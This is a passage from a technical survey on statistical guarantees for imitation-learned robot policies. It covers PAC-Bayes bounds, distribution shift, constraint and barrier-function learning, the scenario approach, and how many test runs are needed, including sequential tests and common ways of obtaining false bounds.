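Ren and colleagues published the tuned bell curves for mugs from a run with 1,000 environments, and their KL works out at 3.7. With that KL, 500 environments and a 2% failure rate in those 500, the square-root formula would guarantee 87.0% success and the tighter version 93.3%, close to the published figure. The KL is small because tuning changed only 20 numbers, the centres and widths of ten bell curves. For pushing and navigation, the KL was between 4.7 and 7.7, still less than the bound's confidence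 term.

If the unit were the mug shape instead of the environment, N could be at most 48. With the same failure rate and KL divergence, the guarantee for new shapes would be about 74%.

Better demonstrations may improve the tighter version of the bound only slightly, but they make good policies much easier to find. Suppose that 1% of the policies drawn from P₀ never fail in the 500 practice environments, and tuning narrows the distribution to those. KL is then ln 100, or 4.6, and the guarantee is 97.4%. If only one policy in 10,000 is that good, KL is 9.2 and the guarantee is still 96.5%. If P₀ contains no good policies at all, tuning can't produce any.

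### Applying the bound to the demonstrations themselves

Demonstrations can also take the place of the N environments. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a *diffusion policy*, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of actions remains. More demonstrations directly reduce the slack in the bound. But the bound applies to the policy's error in predicting the noise added to recorded actions, not to how often the robot fails the task.

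The method reduced this error on all five simulated tasks, each with 140 training demonstrations. The success rate on the hardest task, hanging up a tool, rose from 40.1% to 73.8%. However, the success rate on a transport task fell from 76.1% to 70.1% even though the error fell from 0.062 to 0.022.

The method helps train better policies but doesn't certify them. During training, Yeganegi and colleagues multiply the KL term by between one in ten thousand and one in a million, because on the Robomimic tasks a larger weight kept the network too close to its starting point. As a result, the quantity they minimise is no longer a valid bound. They also run the robot with the average of the learned network weights, whereas the theorem covers weights drawn at random. The method often helped most when data was scarce. With their best settings, 20 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block gave 54.9%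 success, compared with 48.1% for the standard method, and 200 demonstrations gave 95.6%, compared with 90.1%.

### When new environments come from another source

The *total variation distance* τ between two sources of environments is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For example, if τ is 0.05, we can pair environments from the two sources so that 95% of the pairs are identical. For a cost between 0 and 1, the robot's average cost is the same in both environments of an identical pair and can rise by at most 1 in the other 5% of pairs, so the overall average rises by at most 0.05. In general, a shift of τ adds at most τ to a bound on the average cost.

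The full increase can occur, for example, if a robot never drops plain boxes and always drops slippery ones. Replacing 5% of the plain boxes with slippery ones then adds exactly 0.05 to its failure rate, and a guarantee of 88.8% success falls to 83.8%. More practice with the old boxes reduces the slack but leaves τ unchanged.

Moving from simulation to a real robot is such a shift. Ren and colleagues ran their tuned policies on a real arm without further training. In three rounds with 25 mugs, the arm succeeded 25, 25 and 24 times, although nine of the mugs were narrower or heavier than any in the simulation. In the easy pushing task, where the guarantee was 88.8%, three rounds with 15 boxes gave success rates of 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%. In the hard task, all three rounds gave 80.0%, just above the guarantee of 79.1%.

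Ren and colleagues suspect that the shortfall in the easy task came from imperfect images from the real depth camera and small differences in how the arm and boxes moved. Three of the boxes were also heavier than any in the simulation. The shortfall could also be due to chance. The three rounds total 39 successes in 45 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, a robot with a true success rate of 88.8% would do that badly or worse about two times in five. The simulated and real scores may not be strictly comparable either, because the simulated cost depended on how far each box ended up from the target, while the real results are all whole numbers of successes out of 15.

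*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) measures shift by comparing costs instead of environments, which is less demanding. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the user needs only a limit α on how much more often the robot fails in reality than in simulation. Adding α to the simulation's bound on the failure rate gives a bound for the real robot at the same confidence level. The paper acknowledges that choosing α can be difficult. Evidence about α has to come from real runs, because simulation alone can't show how much it differs from reality.

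Majumdar and colleagues instead build the allowance into the PAC-Bayes bound. The user sets a limit on the KL divergence between the new source of environments and the old one, and the guarantee covers every shift within that limit. In their test, the new courses had larger obstacles on average. With 5,000 practice courses, the ordinary bound guaranteed 93.0% success on courses from the old source. The adjusted bound guaranteed 80.3% success on the new courses, where the robot's measured success was 91.8%.

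More practice would have helped only a little. Even if the failure rate on the old courses were known to be exactly 5.5%, their formula would guarantee a success rate of only about 83% on the new ones. They could calculate the size of the shift because they had designed both sets of courses, but an owner who sends a robot into an unfamiliar building doesn't have that figure.

### More places or more demonstrations

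The safest response to an unknown shift is to make the training data as varied as the places where the robot will work. More demonstrations in the same environments are a poor substitute. In a simple model, a robot estimates the average of a quantity that varies as much between environments as between demonstrations in the same environment. With M environments and K demonstrations in each, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/M + 1/(MK). Going from 50 to 200 demonstrations in each of eight environments reduces the variance by 1.5%. Spreading the same 1,600 demonstrations over 32 environments, with 50 in each, reduces it by 75%.

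*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found a similar pattern in real tasks. The team used hand-held grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations, then ran the resulting policies more than 15,000 times in places or with objects not seen in training, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. When they paired each training environment with a different object, performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or 400 in total for eight pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

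They therefore recommend 32 environments, each with its own object, and 50 demonstrations in each. Four people collected that much data for two new tasks in one afternoon. In eight new environments with new objects, the robot folded towels successfully 87.5% of the time and unplugged chargers 90.0% of the time. They expect that more dexterous tasks may need more demonstrations in each environment.

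The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of pairs. For arranging a computer mouse, the score was 0.933 with 32 pairs, and the team's fitted curve predicts that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, or nearly 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per pair. This prediction implies that the shortfall shrinks at about the inverse square root of the number of pairs.

These results describe a trend but give no guarantee. For a claim about new environments, the sample size is the eight test environments, not the 40 attempts made in them. If those eight were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower limit of 47% at 95% confidence for the 90.0% result on unplugging chargers.

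Later work mostly supports the preference for variety but qualifies it. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a policy on each of three equal-sized datasets, then fine-tuned each policy on the same four tasks. The policy pre-trained on a sample of every available task scored 0.46 on average. The policy whose dataset concentrated on tasks similar to the final four scored 0.36, even though that dataset contained more examples of the skills they required. The policy pre-trained on few kinds of scene scored 0.33.

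Variety among demonstrators was less helpful. People take different routes and work at different speeds, and Shi and colleagues found that the differences in speed made it harder for the robot to learn. Removing the speed differences while keeping the different routes improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pre-training data.

The gains from variety also diminish. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), policies for throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks improved and needed fewer demonstrations per object as the number of training objects rose. But the improvement levelled off as scores neared the maximum, instead of continuing to follow a power law.

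The training data also has to vary in the factors that will differ in the new environment. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested two ways of improving an existing policy with data from up to 16 scenes, all containing the same object. The two methods raised performance in unseen scenes by 36.5 and 31 percentage points. With unseen objects, both initially made the policy worse, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. *Teach and Grow* (2026) mentions using learning curves to estimate which factor, such as lighting or object shape, most needs more data.

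Delicate tasks can still require repetition. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision in a skill as largely separate from the ability to cope with new settings. For example, a robot may recognise a socket in any kitchen but not have had enough practice to insert a plug.

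## Safety limits learned from safe demonstrations

A PAC-Bayes guarantee of 93% success still allows seven failures in a hundred, and a robot with low average regret can still cause a rare, serious accident. To prevent such accidents, the robot needs limits that it never exceeds for the sake of speed or convenience.

A penalty in a reward function doesn't reliably set a safety limit. Suppose the top middle cell of the small grid is an open stairwell instead of mud. A robot that learns a penalty of 5 will go round the stairwell on this grid, but it will drive in on the first section's map, where the detour is longer. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) therefore infers *constraints*, which are states that the robot must not enter in any task.

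### What a detour rules out

Chou and colleagues assume that the robot knows how actions change the world and what quantity the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as the number of moves, but not which states are unsafe. If the demonstrator is safe and optimal, every state on the demonstrated path is safe. Every path that would have completed the same task with a lower value of that quantity must contain at least one unsafe state, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

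On the small grid, the detour takes four moves. Any quicker route crosses the top middle cell, so one demonstration proves that this cell is unsafe. On a grid with four columns, the quicker route crosses two unvisited cells, and the detour shows only that at least one of them is unsafe. A second demonstration that passes through one of them would prove that the other is unsafe.

Safe paths alone cannot prove that a state is unsafe, because they are always consistent with every state being safe. Chou and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region to measure how much more can be learned from the shortcuts the demonstrator avoided. Before any demonstration, the grid has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets.

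| Demonstrations | Sets consistent with the safe paths | Sets also consistent with the avoided shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in only two cells. No further demonstration can distinguish them, because no task has a shortcut that crosses just one of those cells.

On larger problems, the computer randomly samples paths that outperform the demonstration on the task's objective instead of listing them all. The most informative ones differ from the demonstration at a single point, which must then be unsafe. Such a path can halve the number of candidate sets, whereas one that passes through ten unvisited cells rules out at most one set in 1,024.

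More demonstrations can't reveal the inside of an obstacle. Chou and colleagues prove that a robot moving at most 5 cm per step can identify at most the outermost 5 cm as unsafe. It may not learn even that much beside a long straight edge, because cutting into the obstacle there doesn't shorten any route. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) therefore labels a state guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe only if the same label holds under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. A cautious robot avoids the unlabeled states as well as the unsafe ones.

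Careless demonstrators weaken the inference. If their routes can be up to 50% longer than necessary, a four-move detour rules out only routes shorter than 4/1.5, or 2.67 moves, which still includes the two-move route. If their routes can be twice as long as necessary, the detour no longer shows that the two-move route is unsafe. The robot can also infer the wrong constraint if it misjudges what the demonstrator is minimising, so *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) infers the cost function and the constraint together.

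*DEMONSTRATE* (2025) still uses the shortcut argument. It simulates random actions and assumes that any path scoring better than the demonstration on the task objective violates a constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) lets the robot choose the start and goal of its next demonstration based on where its estimate of the constraint is uncertain. In simulation and on hardware, including a seven-joint arm, choosing this way recovered constraints more accurately than choosing at random.

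### The most likely constraint

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) allows for demonstrators who don't always take the best route. It applies the softmax formula to whole trajectories, so each permitted trajectory has a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is its total reward. Forbidding a cell removes every trajectory through it and makes the remaining ones more probable.

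On the small grid, suppose each move costs 1, β is 1, and the demonstrator considers only the straight route and the detour. Without a constraint, the demonstrator would take the detour 12% of the time. If the top middle cell is forbidden, the demonstrator would always take it. A robot that initially considers the constraint as likely as not will assign it a probability of 89% after seeing one detour and nearly 99% after two.

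However, a single demonstration that passes through the cell rules out the constraint, no matter how many others go around it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

The method must also limit what it forbids, because forbidding everything nobody demonstrated would make the demonstrations most probable. It therefore adds one constraint at a time, on a state, action or feature, and stops when the next addition barely improves the fit. With 100 demonstrations on a nine-by-nine grid, it correctly identified constraints of all three kinds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold for adding constraints, many of those it added were false.

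In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the program detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three free cells. Missed cells are more dangerous for a robot than wrongly marked ones. The method gives no confidence level for either kind of error.

### Staying inside the safe region

Knowing which states are unsafe isn't always enough to avoid them. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 5 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

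A *control barrier function*, h, gives every state a number that can take account of speed as well as position. The safe region consists of the states where h is zero or more. In each of them, the robot must have an action available that satisfies a condition, which in its simplest form is

rate of change of h ≥ −h

The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For a slow cart that can stop instantly, h could be the distance to the wall in metres. The cart may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, but only 10 cm per second from 10 cm away. The robot can follow any policy, including a cloned one, and correct only the actions that would break the condition.

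It is difficult to find a suitable h by hand for a complicated machine. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) fits one to recorded states and actions. The method requires h to be clearly positive in demonstrated states that are not too close to the edge of the demonstrated region, and clearly negative in a thin layer around that region. The computer generates the points in the layer, so nobody has to demonstrate anything dangerous. The demonstrator's action in each recorded state must also satisfy the barrier condition with some margin.

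These checks cover only the sampled points. To extend them to the states in between, Robey and colleagues use a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the checked quantity can change with distance. If a condition holds with a margin of μ at one state, it holds with a margin of at least μ − Lr at any state within a distance r. The condition therefore holds throughout the region if it holds with margin μ at every sample and every state is within μ/L of a sample. With a margin of 0.1 and L = 2, for example, every state must be within 0.05 of a sample.

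This guarantee allows no chance of error. If the model of the robot's motion and the value of L are right, the robot can stay inside the region indefinitely. Robey and colleagues verified all the conditions for a simulated two-dimensional system, using demonstrations from a controller that was already safe. The demonstrations covered a ring so densely that every state in it was within 0.0167 of a sample. Based on the ring's area, this takes at least 720 samples.

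### What it costs to fill the gaps

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a region one unit wide in every direction, sampling at a spacing of 0.1 takes about 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six. A seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions if the state includes each joint's angle and speed, so it would take about 100 trillion points. If each demonstration records 100 states, collecting a million points takes 10,000 demonstrations, even if no two overlap.

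The same spacing also leaves larger gaps in higher dimensions. The furthest a point can be from its nearest sample is 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.12 in six. Keeping that distance at 0.07 in six dimensions would take 34 million points.

Demonstrations reduce the number of points needed because only the region the expert uses has to be covered. Robey and colleagues advise experts to show how to move away from danger, because such actions satisfy the barrier condition by a wider margin. If L stays the same, doubling the margins doubles the permitted spacing, which cuts the number of points by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 64 in six.

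The team also tried a six-dimensional problem in which two simulated aircraft had to avoid each other. They trained one neural network on expert runs from 400 random starting conditions and another on runs that people flew in a web-based simulator. Both networks kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested, but the team verified the full set of conditions only for the two-dimensional system, so the aircraft result is not a proof of safety.

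*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to robots with imperfect sensors and an imperfect model of their own motion. In its theorem, the sensor error adds to the distance between samples. If that error alone exceeds the permitted distance, no number of demonstrations is enough. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying every condition may not be possible in practice.

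They tested the method in a driving simulator. To create the layer around the safe region, they labelled 40% of the recorded safe states as unsafe, which made the certified region smaller. Even with exact measurements of the car's state, one run on a course not used in training ended in a collision.

Lindemann and colleagues note that if the model of the robot's motion is exact, a computer can sometimes calculate the best action for keeping h positive, so an expert doesn't have to supply an action at every sample. People then have to show only which region is safe, and the computer can generate the dense samples.

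In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) needed between 2.1 and 2.8 million samples, depending on the settings, to certify one barrier function in two dimensions with such a check. They reduced this to between 112,000 and 274,000 by sampling less densely where the margin is wider, away from the edge of the safe region. Their probabilistic version of the check also requires exponentially more samples as dimensions are added.

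*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) also updates the barrier while the robot operates, adapting it to disturbances such as wind or a new payload on a drone. It uses *conformal prediction*, which sets an error margin from the size of earlier prediction errors. The controller is cautious when the margin is wide and becomes less cautious as data arrives. That data comes from operation, not from demonstrations, and the guarantee still depends on limits on how fast the motion can change.

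### Allowing a small share of violations

The *scenario approach* can need far fewer samples because it doesn't try to cover every state. The user chooses d numbers, such as the coefficients of a barrier function, to minimise a cost while satisfying a constraint in N randomly drawn cases, or *scenarios*. By a result of Marco Campi and Simone Garatti, the chosen numbers violate the constraint in at most a fraction ε of new scenarios, with confidence 1 − δ, if

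N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

For ε = δ = 0.05 and d = 10, this gives 520 scenarios. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number to 585. With δ still at 0.05, halving ε doubles the 520 to 1,040, and setting ε to one in a million raises it to 26 million. The state's dimension doesn't appear in the formula.

The value of d matters because at most d scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Suppose a robot records the peak gripping force in each of N demonstrations and uses the largest as its limit. Here d is 1 because the robot chooses one number, and only the demonstration with the largest force affects it. As with the largest sampled regret in the Bayesian bounds, 59 independent demonstrations are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. The formula gives 160 because it simplifies the exact calculation. For d = 10, the exact calculation gives 311, compared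 with 520 from the formula.

*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) states that the theorem requires i.i.d. scenarios, a problem that has a solution, and a constraint that is *convex* in the chosen numbers, which means that any mixture of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. Constraints on the weights of a neural network are generally not convex, and the number of scenarios that determine the solution can then exceed d. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) notes that any known upper limit on that number can replace d in the theorem.

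*Inner approximations of stochastic programs for data-driven stochastic barrier function design* (2023) applies the approach to barrier functions. In Robey and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment, the barrier function had 200 adjustable coefficients, and the conditions on them were convex. If the region is fixed in advance, the formula gives 8,120 samples for ε = δ = 0.05. The number would be the same in six dimensions if 200 coefficients were still enough to describe the safe region.

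If each sample is a single state, however, the barrier condition could fail in 5% of states, and a robot may pass through hundreds of states in one run. Consecutive states also aren't independent. Both problems disappear if each scenario is a whole demonstration and the condition has to hold at every state along it. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes a similar use of whole disturbance trajectories as scenarios. Certifying the safety limit this way takes 8,120 demonstrations, or 520 if a simpler limit with ten coefficients is enough.

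Even then, the 5% applies to new demonstrations by the same person. The robot's own actions lead it to a different mix of states, where it may violate the condition more often.

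## Test runs after training

Running the finished policy removes that mismatch because the robot's own actions determine which states it visits. The number of failures in these test runs gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, and a policy trained on ten demonstrations needs as many test runs as one trained on ten thousand.

Demonstrations can't replace test runs. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, trained a policy for a two-armed robot to fold a towel from 300 demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 28 of 50 test runs after 10,000 training steps and in 46 of 50 after 80,000. Between those two stages, its error in predicting the actions in held-out demonstrations fell by only 16%. Neither the number of demonstrations nor that error would have shown how much the policy had improved.

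### Runs without a failure

Suppose the owner wants to show that a robot fails in at most 5% of runs. If the true failure rate were higher, each run would have less than a 0.95 chance of success, and n runs in a row would all succeed with a probability below 0.95ⁿ, which is less than 5% for 59 runs. So if the owner accepts a robot only after 59 runs without a failure, one that fails too often has less than a 5% chance of being accepted.

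For any tolerance ε and permitted chance of error δ, the requirement is (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 | 90 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of clean runs needed to show that the failure rate is below a tolerance ε is close to 3/ε, so halving the tolerance doubles the number. Perfect demonstrators allow the same fast rate. *Physical AI* calculates that, at this confidence level, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 clean runs and 5.8% after 50.

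The rule can reject good robots. A robot that fails in 1% of runs is well within a tolerance of 5%, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. A plan that allows some failures needs more runs but rejects fewer good robots.

| Failures allowed | Runs to rule out a rate above 5% | Runs to rule out a rate above 1% | Chance that a robot with a 1% failure rate passes the 5% test |
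|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The owner has to choose a row before testing starts.

### Bounds for any number of successes

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a general method in 1934. For k successes in n runs, their lower bound is the success rate at which the probability of k or more successes is δ. At any lower success rate, that probability would be less than δ. For 38 successes in 50 runs, the bound at 95% confidence is 64.0%. When every run succeeds, the method reduces to the rule above.

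The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious. The number of successes is always whole, so the bound moves in jumps and usually holds more than 95% of the time. Vincent and colleagues remove this extra caution with a little-used bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes. With 38 successes, their bound lies between the Clopper–Pearson bounds for 38 and 39, which are 64.0% and 66.2%. The 64.1% they published for the ice-pouring robot is near the bottom of this range.

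They judge a bound by its confidence and its tightness, meaning how close it tends to be to the true success rate. They measure tightness by the *maximum expected shortage*, which is the average amount by which the bound falls below the true rate, calculated for the true rate that makes this average largest. With 50 runs at 95% confidence it is 0.118, so the bound is on average at most 11.8 percentage points too low. Any two of confidence, tightness and the number of runs determine the third, so an owner can choose the confidence and tightness and work out the number of runs before testing.

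No other bound with the same confidence is tighter than the randomised bound, but the randomness can produce strange results. After ten clean runs, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 74.1%. The randomised bound is 79.4% if the random number is 0.5, and 100% if it is above 0.95. One in twenty owners with this record would therefore get a guarantee that the robot never fails. The procedure is still correct 95% of the time, but nobody should act on that result. For a safety decision about a single robot, the small loss of tightness in the Clopper–Pearson bound seems worth accepting.

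Many tasks have graded scores, such as how much water a robot spills. Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores, so the owner can look at the average or at the worst runs. A standard formula for this, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed share of runs below each possible score. With 50 runs at 95% confidence, this adds 17.3 percentage points. If the robot never spilled more than 10 ml in 50 runs, it might still do so up to 17.3% of the time. This bound holds even if the owner chose the 10 ml limit after seeing the results. An owner who chose the limit before testing could use the zero-failure rule instead and get a bound of 5.8%.

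Vincent and colleagues use a somewhat tighter version of this formula. They checked both of their bounds on five simulated tasks, computing 100 bounds for each task from 40 runs per bound. The 95% bounds held between 90% and 97% of the time, about what chance variation in 100 trials would produce.

### What laboratories can conclude from their test runs

Most published success rates come from far fewer than 59 runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 did not report the number of runs. Among the 39 that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was 10 and the median was 15.

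Abuelsamen recommends the *Wilson interval*, an approximate two-sided interval that still gives sensible limits when nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail. The table shows it at 95% confidence.

| Runs | All succeed | Half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% to 100% | 24% to 76% |
| 20 | 84% to 100% | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 93% to 100% | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 40% to 60% |

A robot with ten successes in ten runs may therefore fail more than a quarter of the time. (The exact two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate starts even lower, at 69%.) In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that a system that turns written instructions into trained robot policies succeeded in all ten attempts at balancing a pole on a simulated cart. They also publish Wilson intervals, which few papers do. Each attempt produces a new policy, so the interval applies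 to the system that generates the policies, not to any single policy.

Comparing two policies takes more runs than measuring one, because chance affects both results. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs per policy. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Abuelsamen notes that with 20 runs each, even a gap of 20 percentage points is not statistically significant.

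Starting both policies from the same positions reduces the noise in the comparison. Detecting a gap of 20 points around a success rate of 50% would take about 97 independent runs per policy. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough if exactly one of the two policies fails in 30% of the pairs. That 30% is a guess, since the literature on robot hands doesn't report it.

Toyota Research Institute does 50 hardware runs for each combination of task, policy and condition, and 200 in simulation. The people running the tests don't know which policy is in use, and the order is random. If half of the 50 hardware runs succeed, the confidence interval still extends about 13 percentage points either side of the measured success rate. Abuelsamen proposes 100 runs, and estimates that comparing two policies on three tasks, with a further test on unfamiliar objects, would take 942. At a minute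 per run, that is about 16 hours.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An owner who sees one failure in 59 runs may continue to 93, and after a second failure to 124, since both numbers appear in the table above. Suppose the robot fails exactly 5% of the time. It has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 runs, a further 2.6% at 93 and a further 1.8% at 124. The total is 9.3%, nearly twice the permitted error. Checking a frequentist bound after every demonstration causes the same problem, and *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking several policies, warns that such repeated checking inflates false positives in robot tests.

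The remedy is a test that allows for early stopping. Abraham Wald devised one kind in the 1940s. For a tolerance of 5%, the owner starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each run. A success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95 and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. Each factor is the probability of that outcome for a robot that fails 1% of the time, divided by its probability for a robot that fails 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The owner can therefore keep testing until the score reaches 20 and then accept the robot.

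| Failures so far | Runs needed, number fixed in advance | Runs needed, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

A test that lets the owner continue after an early failure, instead of starting again, needs roughly a fifth to a quarter more runs than the fixed plan with the same number of failures.

Sequential tests can also compare policies. In STEP, which Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025, the user sets a maximum number of runs and a permitted chance of error. The program spreads that chance evenly over the possible stopping points. Before testing starts, it calculates which pairs of success counts differ enough to justify stopping at each point, while keeping the total chance of error within the limit for every success rate that two equally good policies could share.

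STEP would have separated the two versions of the towel-folding policy after 19 to 23 runs of each, depending on the maximum number of runs allowed, instead of 50. In a simulated comparison across three tasks, it needed 392 runs per policy, up to 32% fewer than the 554 and 578 needed by two earlier sequential tests. Policies with similar success rates still take many runs to separate. Two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 runs each, and no test could determine which was better.

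*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores between 0 and 1. Its test, N-SCORE, starts with a total of 1 and, after each pair of runs, multiplies it by 1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score), where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the program sets from earlier results. With a stake of 0.5, a full win for the new policy (a score of 1 against 0) multiplies the total by 1.5, and a full loss halves it. Eight full wins in a row from the start take the total past 20, enough to declare the new policy better at 95% confidence.

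They applied several tests to data from Toyota Research Institute, covering five tasks on hardware and five in simulation. The figures below are total runs across both policies. When a test reached no decision, they counted the full number of runs.

| Test | Scoring | Hardware | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | Either | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP | Success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
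| N-SCORE | Graded | 286 | 598 |
| WSR, an earlier betting test | Graded | 260 | 604 |

The earlier test did about as well as N-SCORE here, so most of the further reduction in runs comes from grading them. In cutting an apple, for example, the comparison was still undecided after 50 runs of each policy with success-or-failure scoring, but was decided after 29 with graded scoring. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on continuous scores. In another dataset, it needed 1,419 runs to separate four policies, whereas WSR used 1,881 and could not separate two of them.

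However, graded scores measure how much of a task a policy completes, not how often it succeeds. A policy that completes 90% of a task and then drops the glass scores much better than one that never moves, although both have a success rate of zero. This difference helps an engineer choose which policy to develop further, but an owner who wants to know how often the robot breaks glasses still has to count the breakages.

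### Combining real runs with simulated ones

Simulated runs are easier to collect than real ones, but their success rates can be very different. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. Earlier bounds based on simulation assumed a limit on this difference. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) instead measure it with a method called SureSim.

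Researchers draw a large number of settings at random and run the policy in a simulated copy of each. They also run the real robot in a random subset of the settings. The estimate of the real success rate is the simulated success rate plus the average difference (real minus simulated) in that subset. Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 of the same settings, the real robot succeeds 35 times and the simulated one 39 times. The simulated success rate is 8 percentage points too high in those settings, so the estimate is 72%.

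How much this helps depends on how often the simulated and real results agree in the same setting. With a success rate of 70%, the variance of a real result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the simulator wrongly predicts success about as often as it wrongly predicts failure, the variance of the difference is roughly the share of settings in which it is wrong. A simulator that is wrong 10% of the time would about halve the variance, but one that is wrong 30% of the time would make the estimate less precise than the real runs alone, even if its overall success rate were right.

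SureSim's confidence interval is valid for any number of runs and any simulator, however inaccurate. In experiments with two kinds of policy, SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware runs to produce an equally tight interval. Badithela and colleagues give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number of runs. Someone also has to reproduce every new object in the simulator, which may take longer than a few dozen extra real runs.

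### Ways to get a false bound

Choosing the best of several policies has much the same effect as stopping at a lucky moment. Suppose an engineer trains ten policies, gives each 59 test runs and deploys one that had no failures. If all ten fail just over 5% of the time, each has nearly a 5% chance of completing its runs without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is 39%. PAC-Bayes bounds account for this kind of choice through their KL term, but the zero-failure rule does not. The engineer can either make 59 new runs with the chosen policy or divide the permitted error by ten, which requires 104 runs without a failure per policy.

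Test runs can also depend on each other. A gripper that is slightly out of line on Tuesday affects every run that day. Statisticians describe this by the *within-session correlation* ρ, which is 0 if runs in the same session are no more alike than runs in different ones, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. For n runs in sessions of b runs each, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average is

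n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

Fifty runs in five sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to 50/2.8, or about 18, independent runs. If all 50 succeed, the limit on the failure rate is roughly 15%, compared with 5.8% for 50 independent runs. Making the five sessions longer helps little, because even unlimited runs would be equivalent to at most 25 independent ones at the same correlation. Fifty sessions of one run each would be equivalent to the full 50, so spreading runs over days and operators gives more information than repeating them in one afternoon.

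The towel-folding test used five starting positions, with ten runs from each. Its 50 runs measure performance from those positions well but give much less evidence about others. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, Abuelsamen recommends counting objects instead of runs, and calculates that a margin of ten percentage points requires 93 objects. Of the 40 papers in the survey that stated how many unfamiliar objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

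Conditions can also change during a test. Vincent and colleagues warn against testing through sunset, when the light reaching the camera changes from run to run. They advise writing down, before the first run, the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting positions.

Scoring errors matter most when failures are rare. If scoring misses 20% of failures, a robot that fails 5% of the time appears to fail 4% of the time, and ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 74 runs with no recorded failures instead of 59. *Physical AI* describes an automatic judge that scored videos of household tasks with 99% balanced accuracy on its training data and 62% on test data. The definition of success also has to match the claim, because a 90% success rate with retries allowed is a weaker result than 90% on the first attempt.

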